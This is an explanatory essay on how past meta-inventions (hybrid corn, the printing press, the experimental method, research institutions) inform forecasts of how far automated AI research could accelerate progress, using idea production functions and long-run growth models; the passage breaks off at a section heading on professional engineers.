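# What past meta-inventions suggest about how fast automated AI research could accelerate progress

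## What is a meta-invention, and how could one change the pace of progress?

A meta-invention is a new method, tool or institution for making discoveries or inventions. Economists usually call this the "invention of a method of invention". Examples include the experimental method, the microscope, the industrial research laboratory and chip-design software. Unlike an ordinary invention, a meta-invention mainly produces other inventions, so a single good one might speed up technological progress across a whole field or economy.

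Interest in meta-inventions has grown because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. An AI system that does the work of AI researchers would be a meta-invention whose first product is better AI. Some people who study this prospect expect it to produce years of progress in months, while others expect a useful but ordinary gain. Nobody has yet seen the full effects of fully automated AI research, and the history of earlier meta-inventions is one of the few sources of evidence that does not come from the AI industry.

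### Where the idea comes from

In the chapter *The Nineteenth Century* of *Science and the Modern World*, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1925) gave the best-known statement of the idea. He called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of that century, and advised readers who wanted to understand the age to leave aside the railways, telegraphs and synthetic dyes. He argued, without measuring any of it, that invention had become faster and more methodical. By his account, writing took about a thousand years to develop and the steam engine about a hundred, and people came to expect the next step only in the nineteenth century. He saw a long stretch of design between a scientific idea and an invention, and thought the new skill was knowing how to cross it by "disciplined attack upon one difficulty after another". He credited German technical schools and universities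 with turning this skill into a profession, so that progress no longer had to wait for an occasional genius.

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957), the economist Zvi Griliches's doctoral dissertation, provides data on one case, a breeding technique that works in two stages. Breeders first self-pollinate corn plants for four or more years, throwing out the weak lines as they go. The surviving inbred lines are less vigorous and yield less than ordinary corn. Breeders then cross two unrelated lines, which restores the vigour, and some of the crosses are markedly better than the original varieties. G. H. Shull proposed this in 1908, but the seed had to grow on one of the feeble inbred parents, which made it scarce, expensive and the wrong size for planting machines. Donald Jones solved this problem in 1918 with the double cross, a cross between two single crosses.

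Griliches was interested in the fact that no single corn hybrid suited the whole country. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area, so he described hybrid corn as "an invention of a method of inventing". Farmers in the southern states could not benefit from the method until someone had used it to breed corn for southern conditions. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, later applied his approach to modern crop varieties in the developing world, which breeders also had to develop before anyone could plant them.

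Later writers widened the category. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer used the term "meta-ideas" for ideas about how to support the production and transmission of other ideas. His examples are all institutions: the patent (which he dates to seventeenth-century Britain), the modern research university, the agricultural extension service and the peer-reviewed research grant. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) uses "meta technologies" for tools that help produce new knowledge, such as microscopes and X-ray crystallography.

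In *Meta is Max*, the economist Robin Hanson defined meta-innovations as innovations that changed how fast other innovations accumulated, and argued that they had by far the largest net impact of all. Defining them by their effect doesn't work for a historical test. If only methods that sped up progress count, then every past meta-innovation sped up progress by definition, and the record gives no evidence about the next one. A test should define them by their purpose, so that a new research method counts whether or not discovery sped up after it arrived.

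### Meta-inventions and general-purpose technologies

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) distinguishes meta-inventions from general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology, in the usual definition that the paper adopts, is used across many sectors, prompts further innovation in those sectors and keeps improving rapidly itself. The paper's example is the electric motor, which brought large technical and organisational changes to factories, farms, shops and house-building. It did so mainly by changing how people made and moved goods, whereas a meta-invention changes how people find new ideas. A meta-invention can also be useful in only a few fields. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, changed how scientists do biomedical research but has no obvious use in energy or aerospace.

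Some technologies belong in both categories. Optical lenses improved eyesight in spectacles, and their use in microscopes and telescopes opened new fields of inquiry. Cockburn and colleagues suggested that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, might be another such case. Difficulties with classification and prediction slow research in many fields, so a machine that does both well could lower the cost of existing projects and also change which problems scientists think worth trying. By their own account, their evidence was thin. It came from publications and patents from 1990 to 2015, in which work on learning algorithms shifted markedly towards applications after 2009. Their opening example, the drug-discovery company Atomwise, had not yet brought a drug to market.

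This double classification has since become common. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, treat AI as a general-purpose technology that also makes it cheaper to create software, data, research and other intangible assets. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, draw a similar conclusion about generative AI, and sort its contributions to research into observation, analysis, communication and organisation. Both works are about AI's effect on the productivity of the economy, while the more dramatic claim is about its effect on progress in AI itself.

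### The claim about automated AI research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out that claim in full in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. They focus on software progress, which is improvement in what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing hardware, because a better system can start work on its successor almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years to build.

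AI systems that are good at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. To gauge the size of the first step, Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. This implies a workforce of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a system with an expert's ability would cost no more to run than present systems do, and it does not account for whether 20 million researchers could find useful work at the same time.

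Chan and colleagues list several frictions. Research gets harder once the easy discoveries have been made, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need computing power and data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Other steps take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

Expectations differ with how much weight people give these frictions. At the high end, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so that five weeks would bring what now takes a year. This holds only if research returns stay near their central estimates and nothing else gets in the way, and they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. If returns are low enough, the same model yields a burst of progress that fades. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson wrote that he was "pretty skeptical"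 of scenarios that depend on one very large jump in any particular technology. Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to produce a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, with a wide range of outcomes. But they caution that earlier digital tools may already be part of the productivity trend, in which case generative AI has to match the contribution of machine learning just to keep growth where it has been.

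### Three speeds

People often confuse three quantities when they argue about this subject. Research output is the amount of work researchers complete, such as experiments run, code written or papers published. AI capability is what the best systems can do. Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces. Economists usually track the part due to technology with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

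Any of these can rise sharply while the next barely changes. A laboratory that writes ten times as much code will not get better models ten times as fast if its staff spend their days waiting for experiments to finish. Greater capability also doesn't translate directly into production. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation take time. Baily and colleagues place the productivity surge from information technology about fifty years after the basic advances in computing of the 1940s.

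Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in terms of capability, but most historical evidence on meta-inventions concerns research output or the economy. A finding that a past method left economic growth unchanged therefore counts more directly against forecasts of explosive economic growth than against forecasts of rapid AI progress. Evidence that AI helps researchers write more code only weakly supports either forecast.

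### The idea production function

To say anything exact about the pace of progress, economists use an idea production function, an equation that links the rate of technical progress to research effort and to the level that technology has already reached. Agrawal and colleagues call the standard version, after Paul Romer and Charles Jones, a workhorse of modern growth theory. One common way to write it is:

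growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research effort (for instance, the number of researchers), and the constant δ sets the scale. The duplication parameter λ determines how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is one half, the field needs four times as many researchers to double its pace, because they repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The difficulty parameter β determines how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. Doubling A halves the growth that a given number of researchers can achieve if β is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β is 3.

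In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economics writer Matt Clancy describes a toy model in which everyone on Earth is a full-time inventor and the population doubles every hundred years. Each step of technological progress takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before. Civilisation therefore advances one step per century for as long as the population keeps doubling on that schedule. The pace is steady only because inventive effort happens to grow as fast as the difficulty of each step.

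Something similar seems to have happened in reality. Agrawal and colleagues report that total factor productivity in the United States grew by 1.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, 0.57 per cent from 1970 to 1994, 1.03 per cent during the information technology boom of 1994 to 2004, and 0.40 per cent in the decade after that, even though the number of research workers grew exponentially. The equation yields flat or falling growth despite rising research effort when β is well above zero. *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* points out that only a limited share of humanity can ever become innovators, so a steady pace eventually depends on a growing population. Automated research matters in this framework because it could increase L without more people.

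The equation has weaknesses that matter particularly for AI. One is that it's unclear what A should measure. Chan and colleagues, who use the same functional form for software, note that one improvement may let a system do an old task with less computing power while another lets it do something new, and they know of no agreed way to weigh the two. Economists have also tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates considered in an intelligence explosion.

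### A one-off gain, worked through

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year. Technology grows at a steady rate when the rise in research effort offsets the rise in difficulty. This happens when β times the growth rate of technology equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, so technology grows at 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3 per cent a year.

If a new method suddenly and permanently made every researcher ten times as productive, effective research effort would rise tenfold and, since λ is 1, growth would jump to 13 per cent. Growth could not stay at that rate, because difficulty, which is proportional to the cube of A, would then rise by about 40 per cent a year, while the supply of researchers would still rise by only 4 per cent. Growth would fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

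| Years after the new method | Growth of technology per year | Level of technology, relative to the path without the method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 1.58 |
| 25 | 2.0% | 1.88 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.06 |
| Long run | 1.3% | 2.15 |

In the last row, ten times the effective effort supports ten times the difficulty. Because difficulty rises with the cube of the technology level, technology ends up permanently at about 2.15 times (the cube root of 10) the level it would otherwise have had. That amounts to a head start of about 58 years, the time it takes the number of researchers to grow tenfold at 4 per cent a year. The gain is one-off, since the pace of progress rises for a time and then falls back.

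Someone who compared growth a century after the method with growth before it would find 1.4 per cent against 1.3 and might well conclude that nothing had happened. Hanson makes a similar inference in his essay on the fifth meta-innovation. He writes that innovation has gone on at fairly steady rates through almost all of history, "implying negligible net meta-innovation at most times", with at least four great exceptions that begin with the rise of natural selection. "Net" matters here because steady growth shows only that improvements in research methods did not outrun the growing difficulty of research by much. The improvements could still have been large, so a steady long-run growth rate is no evidence that meta-inventions were weak.

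Data on growth and the number of researchers are not enough to work out how much meta-inventions contribute. Suppose β is 3, the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and research methods never improve. Technology then grows by 1.3 per cent a year. It grows at the same rate if β is 6, the number of researchers still grows by 4 per cent a year, and new methods raise each researcher's productivity by another 4 per cent a year. The growth rates match although meta-inventions contribute nothing in the first case and account for half of all growth in the second.

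Baily and colleagues state that inventions in the method of invention bring "a sustained increase in productivity growth". In the equation, a single method has this effect only if β is zero, meaning that research never gets harder. If β is positive, growth stays faster only if new methods arrive more often or one method keeps improving.

Sustained acceleration, in which each advance speeds up the next, also requires progress in A to raise L. Hybrid corn did not meet this condition, because better corn does not add to the research effort that goes into breeding corn. In the discussion under *Recursion Magic*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, participants disagreed about how much computers had raised office workers' productivity, and one participant replied that what mattered was the "degree of reinvestable improvement", the part that goes into better tools for making still better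 tools. Fully automated AI research would in principle reinvest everything. If the number of effective researchers grows in proportion to A, the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up when λ exceeds β, that is, when returns to research effort (r = λ/β) are above 1. With the figures in the worked example, progress would slow down even if automation were complete.

New ideas often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations explodes as knowledge accumulates, so progress might have been expected to accelerate all along. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells the economist Martin Weitzman's explanation for why it didn't. Somebody has to investigate the combinations, so research effort eventually replaces possible ideas as the limit on progress. If he was right, growth has been steady for a century because research effort was scarce, which is another reason it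 could speed up if AI companies manage to mass-produce that effort, as they hope to.

### Why historical tests are hard

The meta-inventions that come to mind are the successes, because methods that failed or stalled leave less of a trace. If Jones had not come up with the double cross, Shull's 1908 proposal would be an obscure episode in plant breeding, and no economist would cite it as a method of invention. Cockburn and colleagues do mention symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence from explicit logical rules, which they judged in 2019 to have stalled. A list of famous meta-inventions will therefore overstate what a new research method typically achieves, and a forecaster has to ask how anyone would have identified the successes beforehand.

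A before-and-after comparison also needs a date of arrival, and the biggest meta-inventions seldom have one. Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* (2003) lists "meta-discoveries" that include logic, mathematical proof and the scientific method, and discusses when each appeared. A reader's commentary, *Charles Murray on the Discovery of Scientific Method*, accepts that artistic perspective has a fairly clear era of discovery but doubts that many of the others do.

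A meta-invention's effect is also hard to separate from other changes that happened at the same time, above all growth in the number of researchers. Crawford (2023), in a talk on what speeds up science, lists better instruments, computing power, faster communication, improved methods, new institutions and the rising prestige that draws people and money into research. Most of these grew together, and each contributed to the others. Suppose the tenfold method in the worked example had spread gradually over 58 years instead of arriving overnight. Under the equation, growth would have risen from 1.3 per cent to at most 2.7 per cent before falling again, and a doubling of the growth rate of the research workforce over the same years would have produced an identical curve. To credit the method, a historian therefore needs evidence from inside the research process, such as the cost of a single step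 before and after the method was adopted, or a comparison between fields with and without it.

Finally, the available measures track different things. Patent counts depend on what inventors choose to protect and on the law at the time, so a reform of patent law, which is one of Romer's meta-ideas, can change the count without changing the pace of invention. Baily and colleagues report that an index of AI-related patents in the United States began to climb in 2018 and has stood about 50 per cent higher since 2019. They reasonably treat this as a sign of a surge in AI research, but the index does not show whether each researcher was finding more. Lists of breakthroughs leave out small improvements. Romer's example is the coffee-shop lid that fits small, medium and large cups, a design not yet in use in 1995. He reckons that doubling a nation's average income takes millions of such discoveries.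 Productivity statistics should reflect their combined effect, but only after firms have adopted them, and the statistics also reflect everything else that changed output in the meantime.

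## Has a feedback loop in knowledge sped up progress before?

Economists and historians have proposed two cases from long before computers in which, unlike with hybrid corn, progress fed back into research. In one account, better technology fed more people, and more people produced more ideas. In the other, theory and practice became more closely linked in eighteenth-century Britain as scientists and craftsmen began to learn more from each other's results. If either account is right, the history of that feedback loop may indicate how fast such loops run and what stops them.

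### Ideas and population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of the population loop from two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until income per person falls to the level at which births equal deaths, so technology determines how many people can live. The second is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and everybody can use all of them, since an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

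Kremer writes output as A p^α T^(1−α), where A is technology, as before, p is population and T is a fixed amount of land. Income per person is then proportional to A p^(α−1), and if it stays at subsistence, population must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer regards a third as a generous figure for land's share of output, 1 − α. With that figure, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. Technology itself follows

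growth rate of A = g p

where g is research productivity per person. Population grows three times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is 3gp, which is proportional to its own size. Under ordinary compound growth every doubling takes equally long. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073 per cent a year from the year 1 to 1600, and by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero, as the model requires. The estimate barely changed when Kremer dropped the data from before 200 BC. Random errors in the ancient figures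 should not create this pattern, because an underestimate at one date makes the population look small and its subsequent growth look fast, which is the opposite of what he found.

A correlation between two things that both rose over thousands of years is still weak evidence, so Kremer also compared regions that had become isolated. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from each other. Larger regions presumably started with more people, so they should have produced more inventions.

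| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.031 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the probability of the five regions falling in this order by chance at 1 in 120. His model predicts the population densities themselves less well than their order, since the Americas had about six times the density it predicts. The regions also differed in other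 ways, such as the plants and animals available for farming, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of population.

Kremer's simple model sets λ to 1 and β to 0 in the idea production function, so research never gets harder. But growth can accelerate even if research does get harder. If population is proportional to the cube of A, growth accelerates whenever 3λ is greater than β. With λ of 1 and β of 3, as in the earlier worked example, growth would be steady. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, similarly argues that output can accelerate even while the returns to research fall, because technology, labour and capital all grow together. The condition is stricter for fully automated AI research, where λ itself has to exceed β. So even if Kremer's account is right, past acceleration does not establish that AI software research would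 accelerate.

### Curves, steps and the next jump

Roodman fitted a similar relation to the output of the whole world economy since 10,000 BC:

growth rate of y = s y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s and δ are constants, and the exponent B determines how strongly growth depends on size. Growth is exponential if B is zero and faster than exponential if B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 68 and the one after that 47, and an infinite number of doublings fits into a little over 300 years. The median date at which the fitted equation reaches infinite output is 2047, and Roodman's other choices of data gave dates between 2041 and 2060.

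Because infinite output would conflict with physics, he treats the result as a sign that the model stops applying before output becomes infinite. That might happen after a great rise in output, with AI as the most plausible cause in his view, or after a collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. One reason for caution is that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

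*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The model's doubling time for industry is 6.3 years. The world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which he attributed to a transition that was still under way. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is of similar size, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the abstract, Hanson refers to days instead of weeks. The method is poor at predicting when the next mode will begin. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as either earlier mode, the next one would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

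Whether growth followed a curve or a series of steps matters for meta-inventions. Kremer's model doesn't need meta-inventions to explain why progress accelerates. Research productivity per person, g, stays the same for a million years, and progress speeds up because there are more people. In Hanson's account, the way the economy grows changed at each step, and a new method of finding or spreading knowledge is a natural candidate for the cause. Kremer's data don't rule out such a change. When he ended his sample in 1960, he found a break around 1800 and thought it plausible that research productivity had risen then, although the full sample showed no clear break.

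### What these fits rest on

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that researchers are in "a state of significant ignorance" about growth rates before modern times. He also found that Kremer's model may no longer produce accelerating growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data, and that it probably overstates innovation's role in premodern growth. Kremer acknowledged that settling new land might explain some of the earliest population growth.

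Roodman's data illustrate the problem. His series assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and earlier. Between the few dates for which there are estimates, it assumes that income rose and fell with population. World income per person therefore drops from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer workers shared the same land. His uncertainty range is plus or minus 100 per cent for 10,000 BC and 25 per cent for 1700. Shifting all the figures up or down within that range only moved his median date between 2043 and 2050, so errors that all point the same way matter little. But that check does not cover errors in the timing of premodern growth, and timing is the main difference between a gradual acceleration and a sudden one.

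Both approaches also depend on a handful of events. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance of output as high as the world reached by 1820. Since 1960, output has fallen further and further behind the fitted curve. The model therefore underestimates growth going into the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it in recent decades, the two periods that matter most for a forecast. Hanson extrapolates the next speed-up from three earlier ones, and he gets the first only by treating the growth of animal brains as a separate growth mode.

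In a comment under Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is proportional to output (B equals 1), even though any value of B above zero gives acceleration. He added that Kremer had checked the statistical properties of his errors, which almost nobody else in this literature does. But he accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, and that the data are so bad that sophisticated statistics may add little to verbal argument. He also argued that a series of jumps is no more reassuring than a smooth curve, because each of Hanson's modes is shorter and faster than the last. Garfinkel's criticisms are strong enough to rule out using these fits to date anything, but they don't change the fact that growth was far faster in 1900 than in 1500, and faster in 1500 than in 5000 BC.

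### Why growth stopped accelerating

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) starts with two conflicting trends. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 per cent within decades. But income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

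The population loop could explain both. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population cannot grow infinitely fast, so technology eventually grows faster than population and income per person starts to rise. At first, richer families have more surviving children. Beyond a certain income they have fewer, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. More output then no longer leads to more people. Davidson dates this break in the loop to around 1880. From then on, growth in the number of researchers only just offset the increasing difficulty of research.

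If this is right, AI could close the loop again. Davidson argues that if AI systems could replace human workers in both production and research, more ideas would bring more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly argue that an AI workforce that firms can expand by investment would bring back increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input that can grow more than doubles output. They consider growth about ten times today's rate plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but they do not think high confidence is warranted. Davidson calls growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and also considers stagnation highly plausible, since slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

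A restored loop could also run faster than the old one. Each turn of the population loop took at least a human generation, and world population growth peaked at only about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Factories and data centres take time to build, but they have no such biological limit.

This argument is weak because it relies on one episode and one model. The loop broke once, in a period that also brought mass schooling, electricity and industrial laboratories, and nobody can observe how growth would have changed if birth rates had stayed high. The timing also fits only loosely. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed remarkably steady. Defenders can correctly answer that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population, but then steady growth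 depends on several trends happening to offset one another. Roodman himself says that economists have no theory of steady growth as simple as their theory of acceleration.

Most forecasters have not adopted the argument. In the survey of long-run growth that Davidson cites, the experts on average expected growth of 2.1 per cent a year per person until 2100, and all of them thought it 90 per cent likely that growth would stay below 5 per cent. The survey gave them only twentieth-century data and did not mention AI, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to Davidson's case. The long-run record justifies taking a return to accelerating growth seriously if AI replaces most human labour, but it provides much less evidence about a narrower loop in which AI systems improve only AI software.

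### Theory and practice

Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. He tentatively suggested that the industrial mode of growth might have begun as a new way of spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. The economic historian Joel Mokyr gave a fuller account along these lines in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002).

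Mokyr separates propositional knowledge, which is knowledge of how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do things. The first includes science but also lists of the properties of metals, and the second includes technology but also ways to breed cattle. For most of history, he argues, bursts of invention, such as the one that produced the mechanical clock, faded because makers did not know why their inventions worked. In the eighteenth century, the two kinds of knowledge began to make each other more productive. He attributes this to what he calls the Industrial Enlightenment, a period when workshops took up experiment and measurement, and learned societies brought scholars and makers together.

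The water wheel is a good example. Traditional wheels captured about 30 to 40 per cent of the water's energy. Eighteenth-century engineers such as John Smeaton took open questions from the physics of fluids, built working models and measured the results, and their improved designs reached 60 to 80 per cent. The theory they began with was usually wrong, but it still helped because it gave them something specific to test. They then used their measurements to correct the theory.

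A few good examples cannot show that the whole body of knowledge worked this way. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) is the first attempt to test the idea with numbers. It uses about 300,000 English publication titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. The titles are informative because English publishers used the whole title page for a summary that averaged about 55 words. The main analysis uses only the fields that matter for Mokyr's argument. The propositional fields are applied physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias, and the prescriptive fields are technical works, navigation, scientific instruments and patents. After further restrictions on dates, each of the two main regressions uses about 3,000 texts.

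Few of these works cite one another, so Koschnick measured influence from the wording. He took a language model trained largely on early texts and trained it further on the titles and patents, so that it would recognise, for example, that a "fire engine" was a steam engine. The model turns each title into a list of 768 numbers, and titles with similar meanings get similar lists. From these he calculated two indices:

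- **Innovation** is a title's similarity to the closest titles in its field over the next 20 years, divided by its similarity to the closest earlier titles in the field. A high value means that the field moved towards the title after it appeared.
- **Received spillover** is a title's similarity to the other side's output in the previous 20 years, divided by the similarity of the title's closest predecessors in its own field to that same output. A high value means that the author drew on the other kind of knowledge more than others working on the same subject had done.

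He then tested whether practical works that drew more on theory, and theoretical works that drew more on practice, were more innovative than other titles in the same field and year. Before 1720, practical works that drew more on theory were less innovative than their peers. The relationship changed direction between 1720 and 1739 and was positive from 1740. By 1760 to 1779, a doubling of the spillover index was associated with a 10.6 per cent higher innovation index. Theoretical works that drew more on practice showed no clear relationship before 1740, but by 1760 to 1779 a doubling of their spillover index was associated with an 8.3 per cent higher innovation index.

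The early negative result makes sense, because bad theory misleads people. Scholars who believed that nature abhors a vacuum expected suction pumps to lift water to any height, but the pumps failed above about 10 metres. Some of the early works that lowered Koschnick's estimate described devices that worked but could not make money, such as a burning glass for melting metal.

To check whether the result reflects a general change in how people wrote, Koschnick tested placebo fields, subjects that should have had no effect on technology or science. Borrowing from poetry, drama, biography and similar fields showed no comparable rise. He then repeated the calculation for all 44 other subject classes in the catalogue. In 1760 to 1779 none had an effect as large as the exchange between theory and practice, which gives a p-value of 0.022, close to the lowest possible with so few fields. In 1740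 to 1759 one field had a larger effect, medicine as a source for theoretical works, but Koschnick points out that medicine is arguably propositional knowledge too. The main pattern also held when a language model rewrote every title in a plainer style, replacing more than half of the words.

### Measurement and the experimental method

Koschnick also looked at whether new research methods, a kind of meta-invention, made borrowing more productive. He measured how close each title was to terms for precise measurement, Newtonian mechanics and the scientific method of observation and experiment.

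Precise measurement mattered most when practical works drew on theory. The association between spillovers and innovation was more than a quarter stronger for titles one standard deviation closer to the vocabulary of precise measurement. When theoretical works drew on practice, all three methods strengthened the association, and closeness to the scientific method raised it by about two thirds. Accounting for the three together halved the remaining association in that direction, but reduced it by only 12 per cent for practical works that drew on theory. The three vocabularies overlap, and their separate contributions are hard to tell apart in the joint test. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence available that a method of research, and not only the number of researchers, changed what one field could gain from another.

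Institutions seem to have helped as well. Between 1740 and 1779, practical works by fellows of the Royal Society drew about 9 per cent more on theory than comparable works did, and those by members of the Society of Arts, founded in 1754 to promote useful knowledge, drew about 13 per cent more. It is unclear whether the societies caused this or attracted people who already read widely.

### How much the test can establish

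Koschnick says that his estimates are associations between features of titles and do not identify causes. His comparisons within a field and year remove the effect of anything that influenced the whole field at once, such as a naval war that increased demand for books on navigation. But differences between authors could still affect the estimates, because the main regressions do not control for ability, and a gifted author might both read across fields and write influential books.

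The innovation index is also a weak signal. It has a correlation of 0.02 with later patent citations for the eighteenth century, and of 0.07 with the number of editions a book went through. Measures of innovation rarely agree well, and even modern patent citations have a correlation of only 0.11 with patents' market value. The index measures whether a field took up a work's subject, not whether the work was right about it. Alexander Ross's attack on the natural philosophy of Sir Kenelm Digby is one of the highest-scoring works in applied physics, probably because Digby's subject was influential.

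The result is even further from showing that the loop created modern growth. Koschnick estimated how innovation responds to borrowing but not how much borrowing responds to innovation, and both are needed to know whether a gain grows or shrinks after a full trip around the loop. If each 1 per cent rise in innovation on one side led the other to borrow 1 per cent more, his coefficients for 1760 to 1779, 0.146 and 0.114, would imply that a 1 per cent advance returns as a further advance of less than 0.02 per cent. Such a loop is positive in Mokyr's sense but adds little to the original advance. The true response of borrowing could be much stronger, and the index does not measure the quantity of knowledge, so the calculation only illustrates that a positive loop can be far too weak to sustain itself.

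The evidence linking the loop to the economy is weaker still. Among the 784 patents sampled for the whole period, the association with theory appeared only in 1760 to 1779. It was strongest in industries such as engines, metallurgy, mining and pottery, and absent in textiles, where Koschnick suggests that tinkering may have mattered more. The same test is hard to run for comparison in France and Germany, where industry developed later, because publishers there did not use such long titles. Even if the loop caused all of the later speed-up, the pace was modest by the standards of the AI debate. In Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year over the nineteenth century and increased little, if at all, after that.

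### The printing press

Unlike the other evidence, the evidence on printing compares places that had the new technology with places that did not. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had printing presses by 1500 with otherwise similar cities that did not. The populations of the cities with presses grew about 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600, and they had not been growing faster before.

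Printers may have chosen cities that were already likely to grow, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg developed his press, to isolate the effect of printing. The technique was difficult and at first nearly a trade secret, so it spread outwards with printers who had learned it in Mainz. Cities nearer Mainz therefore tended to get presses earlier, and Dittmar found no link between distance and growth before printing arrived. If distance affected later growth only through printing, the faster growth of cities nearer Mainz is due to the press. The method fails if being near Mainz helped cities in the sixteenth century for some other reason, such as a shift in trade.

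This is better evidence of causation than any available for the population loop or for Koschnick's titles, but the outcome is city population, which is a distant measure of invention. Cities with presses may also have grown partly by drawing people and trade away from cities without them, in which case the gain for Europe as a whole was smaller than the gap between the two groups. Koschnick lists the press among the preconditions for Europe's lead in science, but on his dates theory and practice began to improve each other nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's press.

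## Did professional inventors and research laboratories raise the pace?

The exchange between theory and practice needed people who understood both. One was John Smeaton, who helped improve the water wheel and named a new profession when he began to call himself a civil engineer. Civil engineers invented and designed things for a living, whereas most earlier inventors had been manufacturers who improved machines while running a business. About 150 years later, in the 1920s, American companies began to gather engineers and scientists into research laboratories on a large scale. Both changes were mainly new ways of organising inventors, so they offer a test of whether better organisation can speed up progress.

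### The engineer as a professional inventor

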